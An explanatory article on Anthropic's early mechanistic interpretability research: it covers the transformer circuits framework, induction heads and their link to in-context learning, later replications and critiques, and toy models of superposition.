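# Anthropic's early mechanistic interpretability: Transformer Circuits and superposition

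## From vision models to a readable description of the transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network's computation from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it produces on a given input). Between December 2021 and September 2022, Chris Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic published three papers that extended this work from image models to language models. The papers described the transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, in a form that let people read parts of its computation from the weights. They also linked one small mechanism to a broad ability and explained why single neurons often mix unrelated concepts.

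A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. For any text, it produces a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model has two kinds of layers between the input tokens and the logits. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it.

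Olah had previously studied vision models at OpenAI. In 2020 the online journal Distill opened a "thread" of short articles and expert commentary on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined the main terms. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one InceptionV1 circuit, for example, a car neuron responds to windows above and wheels below. Olah and colleagues also conjectured that the same features and circuits recur across models, though they called their evidence anecdotal.

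Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Distill went on hiatus. The team published its new work on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, because it thought interpretability benefits from interactive articles. Some articles include comments and replications by outside researchers, or later corrections by the authors.

The first paper was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its stated motive is safety. Years after a large model is trained, its developers and users still discover abilities that nobody knew about, some of them harmful. If researchers could reverse engineer a model as programmers do a compiled program, they might explain such problems and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

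### The residual stream

The methods developed on InceptionV1, an image classifier, did not transfer directly to transformers because InceptionV1 has no attention heads. Elhage and colleagues therefore started with toy transformers that had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers and uses both attention and MLPs. They also changed the notation, using different formulas that give exactly the same outputs, because engineers write transformers in the form that runs fastest on a chip, which is not necessarily the easiest to understand.

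The rewriting begins with the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position. An embedding matrix, W_E, supplies its starting value, a list of d_model numbers (768 in most of the toy models). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so after n layers the vector is

x_n = x_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer n)

and at the end an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts it into logits. The authors call this running sum the residual stream. Nothing happens in the stream except addition. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by one matrix and "writes" to it by multiplying its result by another.

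Because reading and writing are both linear, their matrices can be multiplied. If an early layer writes with the matrix W_O¹ and a later layer reads with W_I², the product W_I² W_O¹ gives the strength of the connection from each output of the early layer to each input of the later one, even with thirty layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The model doesn't store them, but they serve the same purpose as the weights between neighboring neurons in the vision work.

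Virtual weights also avoid a problem caused by the stream's lack of a privileged basis. If every vector in the stream is rotated, and all the matrices that read from or write to it are rotated to match, the model behaves the same. The 412th number in the stream therefore has no meaning of its own, and inspecting the stream number by number would be a waste of time. A neuron's activation might have its own meaning, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The rotation cancels out in the product W_I² W_O¹, so the virtual weights stay the same.

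The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons reading from it and writing to it. A single MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons in later layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components free up space by deleting information. Certain neurons have output weights pointing almost exactly opposite to their input weights, which would remove what they read from the stream.

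### Where a head attends and what it writes

The usual description of an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Splitting the matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, in which each head multiplies its result by its own block and adds the output to the stream. The heads in a layer therefore don't interact. This is hard enough to see in the stacked notation that McCormick (2025), in the attention tutorial *Patterns and Messages*, describes working out the separation independently and at first thinking it might be new.

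A single head does its work in stages. At every position j it computes a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j, which compresses the stream's 768 numbers to 64. At the current position i it takes a weighted average of those values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Then it expands the average back to full size with W_O. The matrices W_V and W_O only ever act on the numbers inside one position's vector, while the averaging only ever mixes positions. The order of the two operations therefore makes no difference, and all three stages collapse into one:

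h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, with one vector per position, and h(x) is what the head adds to it. A is the attention pattern, a square table in which A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. Each row sums to 1, and the entries for later positions are zero because a position cannot attend to those after it. The tensor product ⊗ combines two operations. A mixes vectors across positions, and W_O W_V applies the same transformation to the vector at each position. For position i, the formula is h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

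The attention pattern has a formula of its own:

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

W_Q turns the current position's vector into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each candidate position into a key. The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose (rows and columns swapped), so the whole expression is a table of dot products between queries and keys. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives the shares of attention.

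In both formulas the matrices occur only in pairs, so the head can be described without its queries, keys and values, which are intermediate results, by using the products W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the queries, keys and values are vectors of only 64 numbers. Running a model in this form would be what the paper calls "horribly inefficient".

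"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to show that the split is principled. An attention-only transformer runs twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second keeps those patterns fixed. Layer normalization aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the model's nonlinearity comes from computing where to attend.

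### Models with no layers and with one

Take away all the layers and what remains is a model that embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

T = W_U W_E

A zero-layer transformer computes its logits, T, from the current token alone, multiplying it by the embedding matrix and then the unembedding matrix. The best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, the log-probability of each token given only the one before it. The product of these two matrices also appears in the equations of every deeper transformer, as the "direct path" from input to output. There it covers bigram statistics that the other parts of the model don't capture, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

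Full-scale models also contain something like this, though not quite where the formula places it. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained language models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions. They found some with less than 0.2% of the parameters, and the models' performance depended heavily on them. But these weights were concentrated in the first MLP layer, which the 2021 toy models lack.

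With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Reading from the right, these embed the tokens, add the output of every head h to the stream, and unembed. Id is the identity, which leaves things as they are. Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per stage of the model into a sum with one term for each route a token's information can take from input to output. With 12 heads there are 13 routes, one through each head plus the direct path, which is the bigram table again.

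In each head's term, the matrix W_U W_OVʰ W_E gives, for every token the head might attend to, the change in the logit of every possible next token. The head's attention scores expand similarly into W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E, a table of how strongly each current token attends to each possible earlier one. A prediction thus involves three tokens: the source, the destination (the current token) and the output. The authors call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C", since any amount of text may separate A from B.

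Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrates this with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". At the second "Doctor", a head attends back to common surnames, finds "Smith", and raises its logit. Other skip-trigrams look cryptic without background knowledge. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text, one head follows "K" with "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. The one-layer model fails if "Smith" is replaced with an invented name like "Gigamuru", because training gave it no table entries for that name. Handling such names takes a second attention layer, whose heads can use what the first layer's heads wrote.

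### Errors that follow from the weights

The tables also predict particular mistakes. A head that attends to "keep" can help predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its effect on the next token is the attention from the current token to "keep", which comes from the QK circuit, multiplied by the boost that "keep" gives to the output token, which comes from the OV circuit. This can be written as f(a,b,c) = f₁(a,b) f₂(a,c), where a is the source, b the destination and c the output. Neither factor depends on both b and c, so a head that boosts the two correct phrases also boosts "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

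Some invented numbers make the result plain. Let the head give "keep" 0.5 of its attention when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and let "keep" add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then contributes:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| "at" | +1.6 | +1.2 |

When the head raises the scores for "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it also raises them for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", whatever positive numbers it uses. Other heads or the bigram table may partly cancel the error. Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs and thought the model still benefited on balance. They did not measure how much the bugs reduced prediction accuracy or check whether larger models have them.

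Skip-trigrams only approximate what a one-layer model can do, because softmax means that more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that the attention pattern depends on every token up to the current one, but they give this little weight in their account. In a tiny example language, the first token is "up" or "down", the second is "left" or "right", the third is always a full stop, and the fourth is "yes" after up-left or down-right and "no" otherwise. Skip-trigrams add separate contributions from the first two tokens, which we can score by how much they favor "yes" over "no". To predict the fourth token correctly, up + left and down + right must both be positive, while up + right and down + left must both be negative. This is impossible because the two pairs have the same total.

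Two attention heads can do this easily. When "down" is present, the first head puts nearly all its attention on it and writes nothing. When "up" is present instead, the head attends to the second token and writes "yes" for "left" and "no" for "right". The second head does the same with "up" and "down" swapped and the answers reversed. Every entry in the tables is still exact, but whether an entry such as "left raises yes" has any effect depends on what else is in the text. How well a list of skip-trigrams describes a model therefore depends on which tokens tend to occur together.

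### Testing for copying

Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest table entries and noticed that most heads in their one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raises the probability of that same token. Some of this copying compensates for how text splits into tokens. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph", so some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

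"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses eigenvalues to measure copying without reading tables by hand. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Let M be a head's expanded OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. For instance, plural words might all raise one another's logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In the trained model, most heads' eigenvalues were strongly skewed toward positive values, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads were copying. The calculation takes little compute because the nonzero eigenvalues of a product AB are the same as those of BA, so a 64-by-64 matrix can replace one with 50,000 rows.

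Elhage and colleagues don't present the statistic as proof of copying. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal holds each token's effect on itself, so positive eigenvalues show copying only "on average". Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens. The first adds 3 to its own logit and subtracts 1.5 from the second's, while the second adds 2.5 to the first's and subtracts 1 from its own. Both eigenvalues are positive (1.5 and 0.5), yet the second token makes itself less likely. The researchers also looked at the diagonals directly and considered how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures and a reading of the tables also pointed to copying, and that agreement is better evidence than the eigenvalues alone. It is less clear what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copy the gender, number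 or tense of nearby words but not the tokens themselves.

### What it means to understand such a model

An expanded OV matrix has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, or roughly 2.5 billion entries. A 12-head model has twelve of these and twelve QK matrices of the same size. Elhage and colleagues therefore claim to understand the one-layer model only in the way someone understands a giant linear regression, or a large database and what it means to query it. They write that no "algorithmic mystery" is left, but that there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. They compare the result to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules, and say that opening the room has left them with "a giant pile of cards".

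Even this comparison with linear regression seems a little generous, because tokens compete in the softmax. A regression coefficient has its effect regardless of the other inputs, while the effect of an attention score depends on the scores of the other tokens. The authors also note that a head may show a zero where one expects a large entry only because another head already does that job, and that scores for different current tokens have no common scale. They hoped that some way of decomposing the matrices would reduce the amount there is to read. This is reasonable, since each head's tables come from fewer than 200,000 weights of its own plus the embeddings that all the heads share.

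Elhage and colleagues claim little novelty for the mathematics. Dong and colleagues, studying how expressive transformers are, had already derived the same sum over paths, and Shazeer and colleagues had written attention in an equivalent tensor form. The blogger nostalgebraist had used the residual stream's linear structure in the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding to intermediate layers to show how the prediction develops. Elhage and colleagues claim as their own contribution the use of such observations to reverse engineer models.

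Some of the omissions are minor. Biases, the constants that layers add, can be simulated with an extra dimension that always equals one. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it, is mostly linear, and the linear part folds into the neighboring weights. The remaining step divides by the vector's spread, which varies with the input. This reweights the paths from one text to the next and makes it hard to compare paths that run through different layers.

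The MLP layers are harder to analyze. They hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because many heads take input from them or feed into them, an attention-only analysis can explain less than the remaining third. Path expansion can trace a neuron's input, showing which tokens excite the neuron directly and which do so through each head. The neuron's nonlinear function prevents further multiplication, so continuing past it requires knowing what the neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues mostly could not determine this, except for some neurons about 5% of the way through the network that respond to short phrases of similar meaning. They called this a major weakness of the work. They argued that attention was still worth studying because heads in full-sized models also read from and write to a shared stream, so some circuits in those models involve only heads and embeddings,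 and they had already found several they could interpret.

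## Induction heads and the claim about in-context learning

A second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. That output can enter the later head through its queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or its values (V-composition).

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. Write the stream at position i as e_i + a_i, where e_i is the token's embedding and a_i is everything the first-layer heads added there. The later head's attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j is then

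(e_i + a_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + a_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + a_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK a_j + a_iᵀ W_QK a_j

The term e_iᵀ W_QK e_j compares two tokens, as a one-layer model does. In a_iᵀ W_QK e_j, the earlier heads have changed the query, and in e_iᵀ W_QK a_j, they have changed the key. In the last term, a_iᵀ W_QK a_j, they have changed both.

V-composition changes what the later head moves. If one head carries information from position k to j and a later head carries it from j to i, the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head, with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV circuit W_OV² W_OV¹. The number of such pairs grows quickly with depth, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter in large models. In their two-layer model, removing all the virtual heads while holding the attention patterns fixed had little effect on predictions.

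### How an induction head completes a name

The two-layer model used composition mostly to build what the authors named induction heads. Suppose the model has read the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and now reaches a second "D".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token into the stream. The position of the first "urs" now carries a record that "D" came before it.
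2. In the second layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from those records. The key at "urs" contains "D", so the two match and the head attends to "urs".
3. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

When the next token is "urs", the same steps lead to "ley". The K-composition term produces the match. The previous-token head writes a_j = W_OV^prev e_{j−1}, so the term becomes e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev e_{j−1}, which compares the current token with the token before each candidate. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

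With one layer there is no a_j, so the score depends only on the current token and the candidate. The position of "urs" contains no information that "D" preceded it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a theoretical exception, in which one layer can do the task if the model's hidden dimension grows exponentially.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow which are useless on such text, yet the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The weights also supported this account. By the eigenvalue test for copying, every induction head had a strongly positive OV circuit, and the matrix that compares the current token with the predecessor of the attended token was strongly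 positive too. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their large K-composition, but a large matrix isn't necessarily positive, so the check isn't circular.

The paper's diagram of how strongly each second-layer head composes with each first-layer head was wrong. It used the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) of the product of the heads' weight matrices, but the team's software library reordered those matrices to save computation. Reordering is safe for eigenvalues but not for this norm, which can be zero for BA when it is not zero for AB. The faulty values happened to be high for pairings of an induction head with a previous-token head, and they filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism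 is the same, but the model is more complicated than first reported.

### A claim about models of every size

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, despite being small circuits, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues used it more broadly, for the way predictions improve as a text goes on. Their score is how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A score of 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the correct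 token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

The data came from 34 models, including small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and a series of full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed one attention head from a model and measured what changed. Because they could not read the weights of models with MLPs, they now defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit.

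They made six arguments and graded each one. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
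| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
| Heads that translate or match patterns | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Extrapolation from small models | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. They were more confident of the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something, rating that evidence strong and causal for both kinds of small model.

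### Evidence from training and from small models

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. In the small models, the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes. Changes in individual predictions were also consistent with induction heads forming. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the last piece of a repeated "The Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

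This evidence covers large models, but it is only correlational. The full-scale models had just 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, so the match in timing is loose. Perhaps models first learn to combine layers during this window, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. The flat score afterward also doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so later models must get the same 0.4-nat improvement from a lower starting loss, which is harder. Oddly, a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters end up with nearly the same score. The large model is better everywhere, but it gains most of its lead in the first ten tokens.

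To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. Each head got a trainable number α, and its key at position j became a blend of two keys:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The function σ turns α into a share between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" carries information about the previous token, which a transformer normally needs a separate head to provide. With this change, one-layer models went through the sudden improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. This supports the view that induction is the minimum a transformer needs for the improvement. The result is little evidence of what else a 40-layer model might use, which is why the table lists it as "weak".

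Ablation gave the best evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score depended on the induction heads, from the start of the sudden change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score, apparently because it made ordinary prediction worse and left more room for context to help. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, since removing a head also changes the input to neurons in later layers and may break them for unrelated reasons. The team did no ablations on the full-scale models, partly because the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than the model does.

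### Extending the argument to large models

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy. One head attends from a word in a French or German sentence to the word that should come next in the English version. Another handles lists in which each line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, though the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers finish the processing. These few chosen examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broad role, but they don't show how much of in-context learning the heads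 account for.

An induction head finds an earlier case that resembles the present one and predicts the same outcome, as nearest-neighbor methods do in statistics. If the vectors it compares represent meanings instead of exact tokens, the same circuit can match a word with its translation. This is a good reason to expect induction heads to contribute to in-context learning more generally, but it gives no way to estimate how much. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the argument as strong evidence of some contribution in small models and medium evidence in large ones. The researchers also saw signs of a different mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head uses Q-composition to attend to the token after that copy.

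The remaining argument is that the curves for small and large models look alike, so the cause is probably the same. Olsson and colleagues raised the best objection themselves. A large model has room for many kinds of composition that a small one doesn't have room for, and if these all form in the same window of training, together they could matter more than induction.

### Replications and the timing of the change

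The paper includes comments from two outside researchers who checked its findings. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported on two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced a head's attention scores with idealized ones and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, avoided about 65%. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added 10 points. Even in a model this small, the rules left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

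Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioral definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onward. He had also trained models to do induction on synthetic data with contexts of only four tokens, and suggested that whether the heads form depends on how useful they are for the data. Later work on natural text supports this. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or on text with too few repeated word pairs.

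Aoyama and colleagues also showed that the timing depends on the training setup. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, they could predict the number of weight updates before the heads appear from

U = T / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts in each batch, C is the number of tokens in each text, and T is a constant of about 570,000. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch means about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is thus a fact about how Anthropic trained its models. The role of context length is less settled. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a training time that grows with the square of the context length, where the formula above has longer contexts bringing the heads sooner. They studied a minimal artificial task,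 though, and in natural text a longer context also contains more repetition to learn from.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examines why the change is so sudden. The researchers trained two-layer attention-only models to label images from two labeled examples. They fixed parts of the circuit in finished form from the start and watched how the rest developed. Three parts interact: carrying the previous token forward, matching the query to the key, and copying the answer. Each is of little use until the others work, so progress is slow at first and then fast. Copying improved smoothly when the researchers supplied the other two parts, and matching improved almost smoothly when they did the same for it. The induction circuit can therefore produce a sudden change by itself, without a general breakthrough in combining layers, at least in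 a small model on an artificial task.

The same experiments show that ablating heads one at a time can make an important mechanism look dispensable, because the heads duplicate one another's work. Removing any one second-layer head barely hurt accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about 1 percentage point, yet that head alone was enough to reach 98%.

### Few-shot learning and later tests

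Later researchers mostly wanted to explain few-shot learning. Besides induction heads, another possible explanation is a set of attention heads that produce a compact encoding of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for "name the capital" to a model's activations can make the model name capitals without any examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

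Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing one group can also remove heads that contribute to the other mechanism. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially even when they spared the top induction heads.

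The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts token 500 than token 50. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head affected this measure no more than removing random heads did. That finding fits poorly with Anthropic's ablations of small models, although the architectures differ and Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that count as both kinds.

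The critics are largely discussing few-shot learning, while Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by a loss measure and warned that it does not isolate specific abilities. They also helped cause the confusion by introducing the subject with few-shot learning and using few-shot examples to support their case. The majority claim looks wrong for few-shot learning in models above a billion parameters. It has held up better for the loss measure, but the later ablations compare kinds of head and don't establish that induction heads supply more than half of the effect in large models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites ablation as causal evidence only for the attention-only model.

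The measure itself also has a problem. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model without giving it credit for the 31.7% of training tokens it could predict by completing a repeated pair. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the induction test, against 12 in a normal model. The sudden change disappeared, and the gap between tokens 50 and 500 got worse during training. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, the model averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, it averaged 22.1%, against 15.1%.

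Olsson and colleagues' score mostly reflects repeated text, so it tracks the heads that repeat text, and part of the agreement they found came from how they measured in-context learning. The experiment also counts against a suggestion by Yin and Steinhardt, who saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, but none change the other way, and speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still develop when copying is weak. However, some induction remained in their model, so they have not shown that few-shot learning can develop without induction.

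Induction heads remain essential in larger models when a task consists of recurring patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences and badly impaired the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The distinction between the two kinds of head also depends on the test. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that attend to the example answers in a few-shot prompt, much as an induction head would, but do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. The strict definition excludes these heads, though they may be close to the "fuzzy" pattern completion that Olsson and colleagues had in mind.

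Copying is probably only one reason that later tokens are easier to predict. A September 2025 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* compares the features active when a model reads the same paragraph in English and in French. The two sets overlapped more in the last sentence than in the first. For unrelated paragraphs the overlap shrank, so the growth doesn't come from features that are active in any long text. The researchers think the model builds a richer understanding of a passage as it reads. They present the result as preliminary, and they did not measure how much the effect improves prediction or whether induction heads contribute to it.

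## Superposition in toy models

The methods of the first two papers made little progress on MLP layers, partly because many neurons there are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Researchers therefore can't read a polysemantic neuron's weights as connections between individual features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a possible explanation for polysemanticity in networks small enough to understand completely.

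Their explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. Arora and colleagues had earlier suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a sum of one vector per meaning. Two mathematical results also make the idea plausible. An n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if nearly all the entries in the long list are zero.

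The superposition hypothesis assumes that features are represented linearly. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Unlike the residual stream, an MLP layer has a privileged basis, its neurons, which favors features that line up with single neurons. Superposition works against this alignment because there are more features than neurons.

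The definition of a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues didn't want to limit the term to properties that people understand, since a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure unknown to science. They loosely defined a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees away from two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't overlap. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron, although each could have had its own.

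### The model and its loss

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up data with known ones. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

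Column i of W is the direction W_i, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much errors on feature i count. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product W_i · W_j, the amount by which feature j leaks into the output for feature i. This leakage is called interference.

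Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Adapting a result by Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version, up to scale, as

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap between them. Suppose there are two features, with importances 1 and I, and a single dimension. Storing only the first feature (W = [1, 0]) gives a loss of I. Storing both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]) gives a loss of 1 + I, which is always more. In general, the linear model's loss is lowest when it gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are.

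The ReLU removes much of the interference between features. If two features' directions have a negative dot product and only one of the features is active, the interference in the other's output is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it shrinks the outputs of active features too. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs with several active features, which are rare when the sparsity S is close to 1.

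### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, h is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, which is 0.5 here.

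Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and I, with I at most 1. Both features are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller of two random values averages 1/6, so superposition costs (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the second feature costs Ip/3, since the square of one random value averages 1/3. Superposition is therefore cheaper when

p < 2I / (1 + I)

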